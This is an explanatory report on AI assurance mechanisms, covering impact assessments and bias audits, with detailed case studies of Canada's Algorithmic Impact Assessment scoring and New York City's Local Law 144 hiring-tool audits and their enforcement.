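# Safeguards for trust in AI systems: which assurance mechanisms exist and which are missing

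## What is AI assurance, and how does it relate to trust?

AI assurance is the work of checking whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust, and showing the result to others. The term comes from accountancy, where an outside accountant examines a company's books so that investors don't have to rely on the directors' word. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study of people in the field, adopts the same definition. Assurance includes impact assessments, audits, certificates and mathematical proofs that software meets its specification. Aviation and pharmaceuticals have long relied on such checks. The AI field has adopted some of them piecemeal, and it is often unclear how much they achieve there.

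### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), following older research on automation, defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does when the result is uncertain. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the system and the people who run it that make this willingness reasonable. People may trust a technology that does not deserve it, which exposes them to harm, or refuse to trust one that does, which deprives them of a tool that works. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), calls these misplaced trust and unjustified mistrust.

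More trust in AI is not always better. Dias's policy brief on developing countries, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, notes that people in some of these countries already rely on AI too heavily, while people in others are sceptical of it. Good assurance should make the first group trust bad systems less and help sceptics trust the good ones.

Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets a stricter condition: the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A bank manager who trusts a good model because the salesman was charming doesn't meet this condition, since he would have trusted a bad model too. Experimenters typically test for calibration by making a tool better or worse and measuring how much its users rely on it. This is a crude measure of trust because it often only counts how many times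 users follow the tool's predictions. An employee whose boss has ordered her to follow them will appear to trust the tool even if she doesn't.

According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, people will accept even a safe system blindly or reject it wholesale if nobody concerned understands it. CDEI therefore sees two problems for assurance to solve: finding out whether a system deserves trust, and giving each person the evidence in a form they can use.

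That evidence differs depending on who needs it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model wants to know whether the model predicts defaults among its own customers better than its present method does, and whether the vendor's figures are accurate. The regulator wants to know whether the bank obeys lending and equality law across all its applicants, so it needs records of decisions, error rates for different groups and proof that someone at the bank is responsible. A woman the bank has turned down needs to know that a model scored her, which facts about her it used, and how to get a person to review the decision. If the model used a missed payment from the file of someone with the same name, excellent accuracy figures from the vendor and group statistics that satisfy the regulator would not help her get the mistake corrected.

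People affected by an AI system are badly placed to get what they need in order to trust it. CDEI's table of everyone involved in assurance lists each party's role in demonstrating trustworthiness and what that party needs in order to trust. Developers, executives, regulators and even journalists have a role, but the role listed for affected individuals is "N/A". They depend on what others choose or are required to show them.

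*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and so discount every seller's claims. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

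Honest sellers put themselves at a disadvantage if they publish what they know. A firm that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and claimants a list of them, while a rival that stays quiet avoids that exposure. And because nobody has verified the disclosure, it earns only limited trust. Papakonstantinou and colleagues are arguing for independent certification, so they have reason to portray the market negatively, but their point about disclosure holds whether or not certification is the solution.

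### What assurance consists of

CDEI takes from accountancy a list of five things that an assurance engagement needs: three parties, a definite subject matter, criteria to judge it by, enough good evidence, and a conclusion. One party is responsible for the subject matter, another examines it, and the third relies on the result. In the bank's case, these are the vendor, an assessor and the bank. The subject matter might be the model's error rates for applicants of different ages, and the criterion might be the largest gap allowed between the age groups' rates.

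Assurance depends heavily on the criteria used. Without agreed standards, the UK government says, "we have advice, not assurance". Conclusions also vary in strength. Accountants give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, with "reasonable" implying more confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a comparable scale for audits of AI companies, so that readers can tell how far to rely on a conclusion and which assumptions remain untested.

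Many writers use "audit" and "assurance" interchangeably, but Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their usage, an audit looks for faults in what a system produces, mostly after release, while assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the international standards bodies, defines "audit" more broadly, as an objective evaluation of how far something meets requirements set beforehand. An audit in that sense is one of several assurance mechanisms, and it can happen at any time and cover a process as well as a product.

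| Stage | Mechanism | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Impact assessment | A structured account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it |
| Before use | Performance testing and formal verification | Measuring the system against set requirements, or proving mathematically that it meets them |
| Before use | Conformity assessment | The procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before sale or use |
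| Before use, with later renewal | Certification | A body attests that a product, person or organisation meets a standard |
| Mostly during use | Audit | An examination against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding |
| During use | Monitoring | Watching how the system behaves as its users and data change |
| During use | Algorithm register | A list, usually public, of the AI or automated systems an organisation uses |
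| After harm | Incident reporting | An account of an event in which a system caused harm, or of a near miss, in which it could have but did not |
| After harm | Redress | The means by which an affected person gets a decision explained, reviewed, corrected or compensated |

These mechanisms suit different kinds of question. CDEI places them on a spectrum, from impact assessment, for harms that are uncertain and hard to observe, to formal verification, for properties that people can state exactly. Nobody can formally prove that a system's outputs are fair. A test before release captures only a single moment, and the system's users and uses change afterwards. The UK government concludes that no single technique is enough, and that a few techniques can suffice for a low-risk use but a high-risk use needs a stronger combination.

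### Who does the checking

The standard vocabulary classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. In a first-party check, an organisation examines its own product or itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as the bank has in the vendor's model. A third-party check is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO/IEC adds that a check is still first-party if the provider hires an outside consultant and controls the work.

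Writers on AI don't all use "third-party" in the ISO/IEC sense. Groves and colleagues classify auditors by contract. An auditor engaged by the AI company is second-party, and only a reviewer with no contract is third-party. An accountancy firm that audits the vendor for a fee might therefore be third-party to a standards body but second-party to them. Kim and colleagues count as third-party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include someone on another team at the same company. The ISO/IEC sense applies from here on, but anyone who meets the phrase "third-party audit" elsewhere should find out who chose the auditor and who paid.

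CDEI judges that in many cases first- and second-party checks of an AI system will not be enough to justify trust. Insiders know the system best and can see everything, and banks have long treated checking their own models as a crucial in-house function, but insiders also have an interest in the result. Internal arrangements are also fragile. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft its Ethics & Society division, and that outsiders can see little of such changes.

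The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a policy memo from September 2026, contrasts AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, whose makers cannot simply vouch for their own products. It says that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked. This is slightly overstated, since some governments have set up their own testing bodies, but the general picture is fair. Outside assessment is not enough by itself, though. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, also from September 2026, warns that a badly designed scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people.

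### Model, system or organisation

It also matters whether the assessor checks the model, the system in its setting, or the organisation. The bank's model is software that turns an applicant's data into a number, and an assessor can test it on a laptop with old loan records. The system in its setting also includes the cutoff below which the bank says no, the accuracy of the files that feed the model, the staff who may overrule it, and the particular people who apply. A model that passes every test can still do damage if the bank sets the cutoff carelessly or buys bad data. Checking the organisation means asking who at the bank or the vendor is responsible, what records they keep, and whether they follow their own rules.

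Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that almost all AI evaluation stops at the model and its outputs and does not examine the effects on people. Dias likewise holds that nobody can assess AI in isolation from how people develop and deploy it. Examining the organisation does not fill the gap, because good procedures show which steps a company took but not what resulted. Kim and colleagues therefore examine both process and results, but concede that they have not shown that better process causes better results.

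The kind of AI determines which object deserves most attention. One common category is the high-risk system, an AI system that a law subjects to stricter duties because of its use, for example in hiring, credit or policing. The same scoring software might therefore be high-risk when a bank uses it to decide on loans, but carry no extra duties when a shop uses it to pick customers for a mailing.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with such a model, so evaluators mainly assess what it can do and how its developer handles the dangers.

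### Duty, method, access, enforcement, consequence

An examination protects people only if it has consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines one party as accountable to another if the other can request information from it, discuss that information with it and impose a sanction. Kun gives the example of Clause 61 of Magna Carta, which allowed four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and gave the twenty-five the right to use force if he did not provide it. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. The rejected loan applicant is in roughly the same position as the barons before Magna Carta, with no formal way to claim redress or impose a sanction.

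To apply this idea to a particular safeguard, it helps to break it into five links:

1. Duty: a rule obliges someone to carry out the check.
2. Method: a procedure exists that would find the fault if the fault were there.
3. Access: the checker can get at the data, documents and people that the check requires.
4. Enforcement: some authority notices when the check does not happen, or when someone does it badly, and can compel a proper one.
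5. Consequence: a bad finding leads to something, such as a repair, a withdrawal, a fine or compensation.

A safeguard can be missing at any of these five points, and later sections check each mechanism against them. Enforcement and consequence are easy to confuse because Kun allows for a sanction both when a party refuses to answer (enforcement) and when it has answered and the judgment goes against it (consequence). If the bank never audits its model and nobody objects, enforcement is missing. If it does the audit, finds that the model marks down applicants from one district for no good reason, and carries on as before, consequence is missing.

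Safeguards are weak when no one has a duty to use them. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) illustrates this with the record of a group that audits AI in the Global South. Every engagement it describes took place because a development bank, a development agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it, and none because of a legal obligation. The group denies that cost or technical difficulty explains why such work is scarce, since its own audits were small and cheap. They were cheap partly because the group could learn from several hundred earlier audits, as it admits, so a new auditor's costs would probably be higher.

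Even where a duty exists, the method may be poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports a lack of robust tools, metrics and standards for auditing AI. A new standard helps only if it is precisely drafted. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that courts rely on to interpret DNA evidence, describes how a loosely drafted standard can lend credibility to audits that comply with it but don't achieve what its drafters intended.

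Assurance firms told the British government that they often cannot get the information they need, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Their clients worry about revealing commercial secrets, are under pressure to release products, or don't realise that their systems pose risks. Some also fear that sharing too much would make the systems less secure, a reasonable fear when nobody has settled what an assessor needs to see. Auditors who work without a company's permission also have little legal protection if the company sues.

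On the last two links, Kim and colleagues observe that AI audits rarely lead to anyone being held to account. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and identifies enforcing consequences as the critical bottleneck. This finding is based on interviews, so it is a judgment by people close to the problem, not a measurement. The same study cautions against relying on penalties alone, because heavy penalties can discourage companies from engaging at all, while rewards encourage them to engage.

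## What does an impact assessment do before an AI system is used?

In an impact assessment, an organisation usually describes the system and its purpose, identifies the people it affects, rates how severe and how likely the harms are, chooses measures to reduce them, decides whether to go ahead, publishes the result, and reassesses when the system changes.

Since April 2020, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a new system goes into production. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A tool that helps decide visas or benefits is covered,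 but a private bank's credit-scoring model isn't, because the directive binds only federal institutions.

### One assessment, step by step

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool in its Employment Insurance programme show how the steps work in practice. When new information arrives about a claim, staff have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these recalculations arise each year, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change, so that officers could focus on the rest.

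The people affected are the claimants. On the form, the department answered that they are not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes are not very high. It consulted its own lawyers, privacy office and policy staff, but nobody outside government.

The department then rated the severity of the harms, choosing "little to no impact" for rights, dignity, health and economic interests. It had to justify each rating, and for several it pasted in the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, which explains why it wants the tool but doesn't address harm to claimants. Its answer on economic interests is better because it describes the worst case, in which a claimant is owed more money but the model marks the claim as "no change". The department adds that the model identifies no-change claims at a rate of 90%. That could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, or that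 90% of the claims it marks "no change" need none. Only the second figure would show how often the tool closes a case wrongly. The form has no separate question about likelihood, which would have forced the department to specify which it meant.

For mitigation, the department listed random spot checks by staff, a way to overrule the system, and a full recalculation for any claimant who asks about their file. The tool was rated Level I, the lowest of four levels, so the department didn't have to tell claimants that a model was involved. Some claimants who were owed money would therefore have had no particular reason to ask about their file.

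### How Canada turns answers into duties

The questionnaire has grown since that assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each risk answer adds points to a raw impact score, up to a maximum of 169. The last column below gives illustrative scores for an invented tool that approves or refuses housing-benefit claims after comparing them with tax records. The maximums are real.

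| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 88 |

Mitigation answers earn up to 77 points on a separate scale. If a project earns at least 80% of them, or 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score; otherwise, the score doesn't change. The result, as a share of the maximum, determines the project's level and therefore which extra duties apply. The duties in this table come from the 2023 text of the directive. The government amended it in June 2025, but under the Secretariat's current guidance, peer review and human involvement still vary with the level.

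| Level | Share of maximum | Points, roughly | Main duties (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | Up to 42 | A published general explanation of how the system reaches common decisions |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | 44–84 | Review by at least one qualified expert; notice to clients; an explanation to anyone refused |
| III: high | 51–75% | 87–126 | As Level II, plus a human must make the final decision, staff must take training courses, and the department's top official must approve the system |
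| IV: very high | 76–100% | 129 and above | As Level III, but with at least two experts, recurring training and approval by the Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, testing for bias and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

The invented tool has 88 points, or 52% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If it has 61 mitigation points, or 79% of the mitigation maximum, it gets no credit for them and stays at Level III, so a human has to make the final decision on every claim.

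Departments fill in the questionnaire twice, once at the start of design and again before launch. Between the two, the team starts to log each time staff overrule the tool. In the version that the Employment Insurance team used, this answer was worth one point. If it still is, the tool now has 62 mitigation points and qualifies for the 15% deduction, so its score falls to 74.8, or 44%, and it drops to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, it can now refuse people housing benefit with no human involved, and the department's top official no longer has to approve it. The log is useful, but it hardly changes the danger to claimants.

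Most projects do not score so close to the boundary between levels, and the credit lowers the level only for those in the lower part of their band. A Level III project with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III however good its mitigations are. Answers to the risk questions can also move a project up a level. In the Employment Insurance assessment, connecting to other IT systems added four points, as much as using personal information did. Four points would raise a tool with 84 points from Level II to Level III.

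That assessment also shows that the form gives data handling heavy weight. Of the tool's 30 points, 18 came from the data questions, while each rating of "little to no impact" on people added just one. The level also depends on the version of the questionnaire. In the department's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a similar tool, completed by the same analyst, the score was 27 points and the result was Level II. The later tool scored 30 on a newer version but was rated Level I.

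The Secretariat's current guidance tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigations, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is hard to defend for risks, because the less a team knows about its system, the safer the system looks.

### The EU's version, and the international standard

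Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do one before first using any kind of high-risk system except those for critical infrastructure. So must any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI would not have to do one, even though the Act treats hiring as high-risk.

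The assessment must contain six things:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own processes
- over what period and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

Article 27 has no points or levels, and a worrying answer triggers no further duties under it. But it requires deployers to describe their own setting, which a developer testing the model in advance can't do well. The Act weakens this requirement by letting deployers rely, "in similar cases", on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. If a deployer has already met some of these obligations through a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data, the new assessment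 only has to complement it.

The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval or publish the assessment, although another part of the Act requires public authorities to enter a summary in an EU database. The regulator therefore gets the full document while the EU public gets at most a summary, whereas Canadians can read a department's answers.

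Many private companies fall outside both schemes. They can use ISO/IEC 42005, which the international standards bodies published in 2025 as guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part and sign it off, what to record about the data, the model and the setting, and when to repeat it. The assessment should cover benefits as well as harms, and the effects of failures and foreseeable misuse, which Article 27 does not list. The guidance also explains how the assessment fits into ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI across an organisation. That standard requires impact assessments, and companies can get certified against it. ISO/IEC 42005 has no criteria for passing, so a company that says it followed the guidance may have done so carefully or barely at all.

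### How many assessments exist, and do they change anything?

Canada has published few assessments. In 2024 researchers counted only 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Departments have published others since. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists one from November 2025 for a model that helps decide study permit extensions.

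The number of systems is much larger. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a list of more than 400 systems in 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 409 entries and found that few mentioned a completed assessment. It also cites an independent tracking project that found public assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated government tools (4%).

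None of these counts separates out the systems that need an assessment, so they can't give a compliance rate, and it would be wrong to conclude that 96% of these tools break the rules. The directive applies only to systems in production, which made up 39% of the 409 in the register, while 44% were still in development. About 86% of the 409 were for government staff, and many of those translate, search or summarise documents without helping to decide anyone's case. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that some departments are not doing what the directive requires, and Das and colleagues interpret it that way.

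The government's own reviews have been fairly critical. In a consultation notice for one of them, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described "critical gaps that limit the directive's relevance and effectiveness". Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation draft, listed periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the problem areas. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments that followed in 2023 widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanation and peer review. The fourth review led to changes in June 2025 that gave the questionnaire more detailed questions and officials more room to explain their answers. An earlier version had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

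These changes have not fixed the problem of thin answers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer. The immigration department described bias tests, audit trails and records of overruled decisions, but repeatedly noted that the documents were not public. The department put the system at Level II and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but only an officer can refuse it.

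The study compared the assessment with posts on Reddit by applicants, who described long waits and refusals they couldn't understand. One was trying to bring her parents over before she gave birth. The posts can't show that the sorting system delayed anybody, but they point to a possible harm. A system that speeds up simple applications may leave the others waiting, and the assessment contains little about how sorting affects processing times.

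The visa case also shows how a department responded to outside criticism of its system, which is rarely visible. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model and praised its simplicity, but recommended trying more complex types such as neural networks. The department kept its decision tree, a model that works through a series of explicit questions, because it was easier to explain. This was a reasonable decision, and the department had to give its reasons in public.

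None of these studies describes a project that an assessment stopped. Such projects would be hard to find because departments publish the final assessment shortly before launch, so if they abandon a project at the design stage, they may never publish its assessment. The guidance also asks them to publish only the second of the two assessments. If the first one led a team to drop a source of data or put a human back in charge, outsiders would see only the improved system. Publishing both would take little work and would let researchers see what had changed.

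### The case against, and the reply

Critics say that departments mark their own work, that they do it too late, and that nobody can refuse.

The first complaint is the most serious, because the people who complete the form usually want the project to go ahead. An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invited them to use it as many times as they needed, which helps teams that are honestly refining a design but also teams that are looking for a lower impact level. The Secretariat's central team offers help, but the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, based on interviews with that team in 2024, reports that departments don't have to work with it and that the quality of assessments is uneven.

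Peer review is supposed to correct for this. In *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, set out to validate the immigration department's assessment of its work permit model. But the Government of Canada's 2025 guide to peer review requires a review only from Level II upwards, and the department's own score sets the level. A team that wrongly scores its system at Level I therefore avoids the review that might have caught the mistake. The Employment Insurance tool was at Level I, so it didn't need a review.

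The rules on timing are better than the critics suggest, because they call for a first assessment at the beginning of design. But the public sees an assessment only when the department has already spent its money and the system is nearly ready.

The complaint about refusal is partly right. Under the 2023 text of the directive, the department's top official could turn down a Level III system, and the Treasury Board could turn down a Level IV one. Levels I and II didn't need their approval. No score forbids a system, and even the maximum of 169 points would only add duties. The Treasury Board can penalize departments that break the directive, but only for failing to follow the procedure, so a department that properly assesses a harmful system and then launches it has complied.

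Defenders reply that an assessment records claims that other people can test later. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian immigration lawyer already uses published assessments to understand the systems that affect his clients. The questionnaire is open source, so outsiders can enter a department's published answers, replace the ones they doubt and see whether the impact level changes. For systems built on a vendor's software, the directive reserves the government's right to test that software and bring in outside auditors.

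This is a good reply if the record contains something to test, but it often contains little. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) objects that the form asks whether a department has a documented process for handling unexpected effects, but not for the design details that might cause them. An outsider can't check a "yes" to that question without seeing the process. The department might also use the assessment to defend itself if a claimant sues over a wrongly closed case. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper from the tool's development, listed among the merits of impact assessments that they are evidence of due diligence and can limit liability.

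The Employment Insurance assessment is more useful than most in this respect because it names a specific error and gives a figure. An auditor could take a few hundred claims the tool closed, recalculate them by hand, and count how many people should have received more money.

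## What does an audit of an AI system test, and what can it miss?

Some audits check past decisions, for example by recalculating a few hundred closed benefit claims by hand, which would require the department's files. Others require much less, because the auditor only gives the system invented cases and records the outputs. Still others examine the organisation's records without testing the system at all. These methods test different things, so a company may truthfully say that its system passed an audit even though nobody checked what matters to the people it affects.

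### Three ways to audit a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores.

Outsiders can test this arrangement without the retailer's help. They submit pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a man's or a woman's name, and compare the replies. If the replies to many pairs consistently favor one sex, the name must have caused the difference. Statistics on real applicants can rarely prove this. But the outsiders can't tell whether the software or a recruiter reacted to the name, and they learn nothing about details they didn't vary.

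An auditor with access to the retailer's data and the vendor's code can find out how the software scored every real applicant and which facts it used. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) contrasts this with "black-box" access, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. It also mentions a compromise for vendors with trade secrets, in which an interface lets auditors run any test they like without seeing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Even with full access to the software, an auditor can't see what recruiters do with the scores unless the retailer records it.

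In a governance review, the auditor questions staff and reads records to find out who chose the score needed for an interview, whether anyone tested the software before the retailer bought it, and what happened to complaints. The review can reveal that nobody at the retailer is in charge of the software, which no test of its outputs would show, but it can't establish that the scores are fair. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers who study governance reviews and those who study technical audits have little to do with each other.

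### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, calls for a very narrow audit of data. Since July 2023 it has barred employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

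The auditor's main task is to calculate the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor does this for groups defined by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. If the retailer's software selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

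If the software selects two more women, their rate rises to 26/80 = 0.325 and the ratio to about 0.81, which is above the line. In a sample this small, a gap at least as large as the original one would turn up by chance about one time in six, even if the software were equally likely to pick men and women. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap, but the ratio would still be 0.75, so a reader who sees only the ratio can't tell the two cases apart.

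Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit reports a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, may publish it and keep using the software. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but the EEOC enforces them nationally and the Commission on Human Rights does so in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency in charge of Local Law 144, can penalize an employer for failing to publish a summary, but not for terrible results. Of the five links a safeguard needs, the law therefore includes the duty but lacks a consequence for poor results.

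The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Software that picked applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1 in a large sample, although it would be useless for finding good staff. The audit leaves out disability, age and pregnancy, so software that marked down every applicant with a speech impediment could still get perfect ratios for sex and race.

For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample, which can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's ratio is then 1. But if the retailer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure disparities at every point in the range of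 scores.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to a single group. That group's true selection rate then lies between two bounds:

selected / (known applicants + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (known applicants + missing)

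If 20 of the retailer's applicants didn't state their sex and all of them were women, the women's rate could be as low as 24/100 or as high as 44/100. The men's rate is 0.40, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.10. In the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked data on some applicants, and 70% of the ratios for which they could calculate bounds could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the 70% fell to 28%.

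### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers were publishing audits a few months after the law took effect. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, the share with an audit was also 5%.

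The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including human judgement. A retailer that gave the software's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40% would need an audit, but one that reversed the weights would not. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't see the weights. Someone who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law did change some behaviour.

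Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool. Selective publication could explain why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

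Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger set of 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The audits often gave no ratio for Pacific Islander and Native American applicants because the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

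The rules let auditors of hiring tools pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies, all of tools from the vendor HireVue, seem to share the same underlying results. Where real data are too scarce, auditors may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. In some cases they took applicants' scores from a random number generator, so the audit didn't test how the tool scores people.

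### How the city enforced the law

Mayuga (2025), then head of DCWP, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources for the job. She said the agency had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

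The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors tested the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Because the hotline was so unreliable, this count is a very poor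 measure of how many employers broke the law.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so reviewing them could not identify employers that ignored the law altogether.

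Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it dependent on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, get technical help from the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, either of which would have tested whether non-compliance is widespread.

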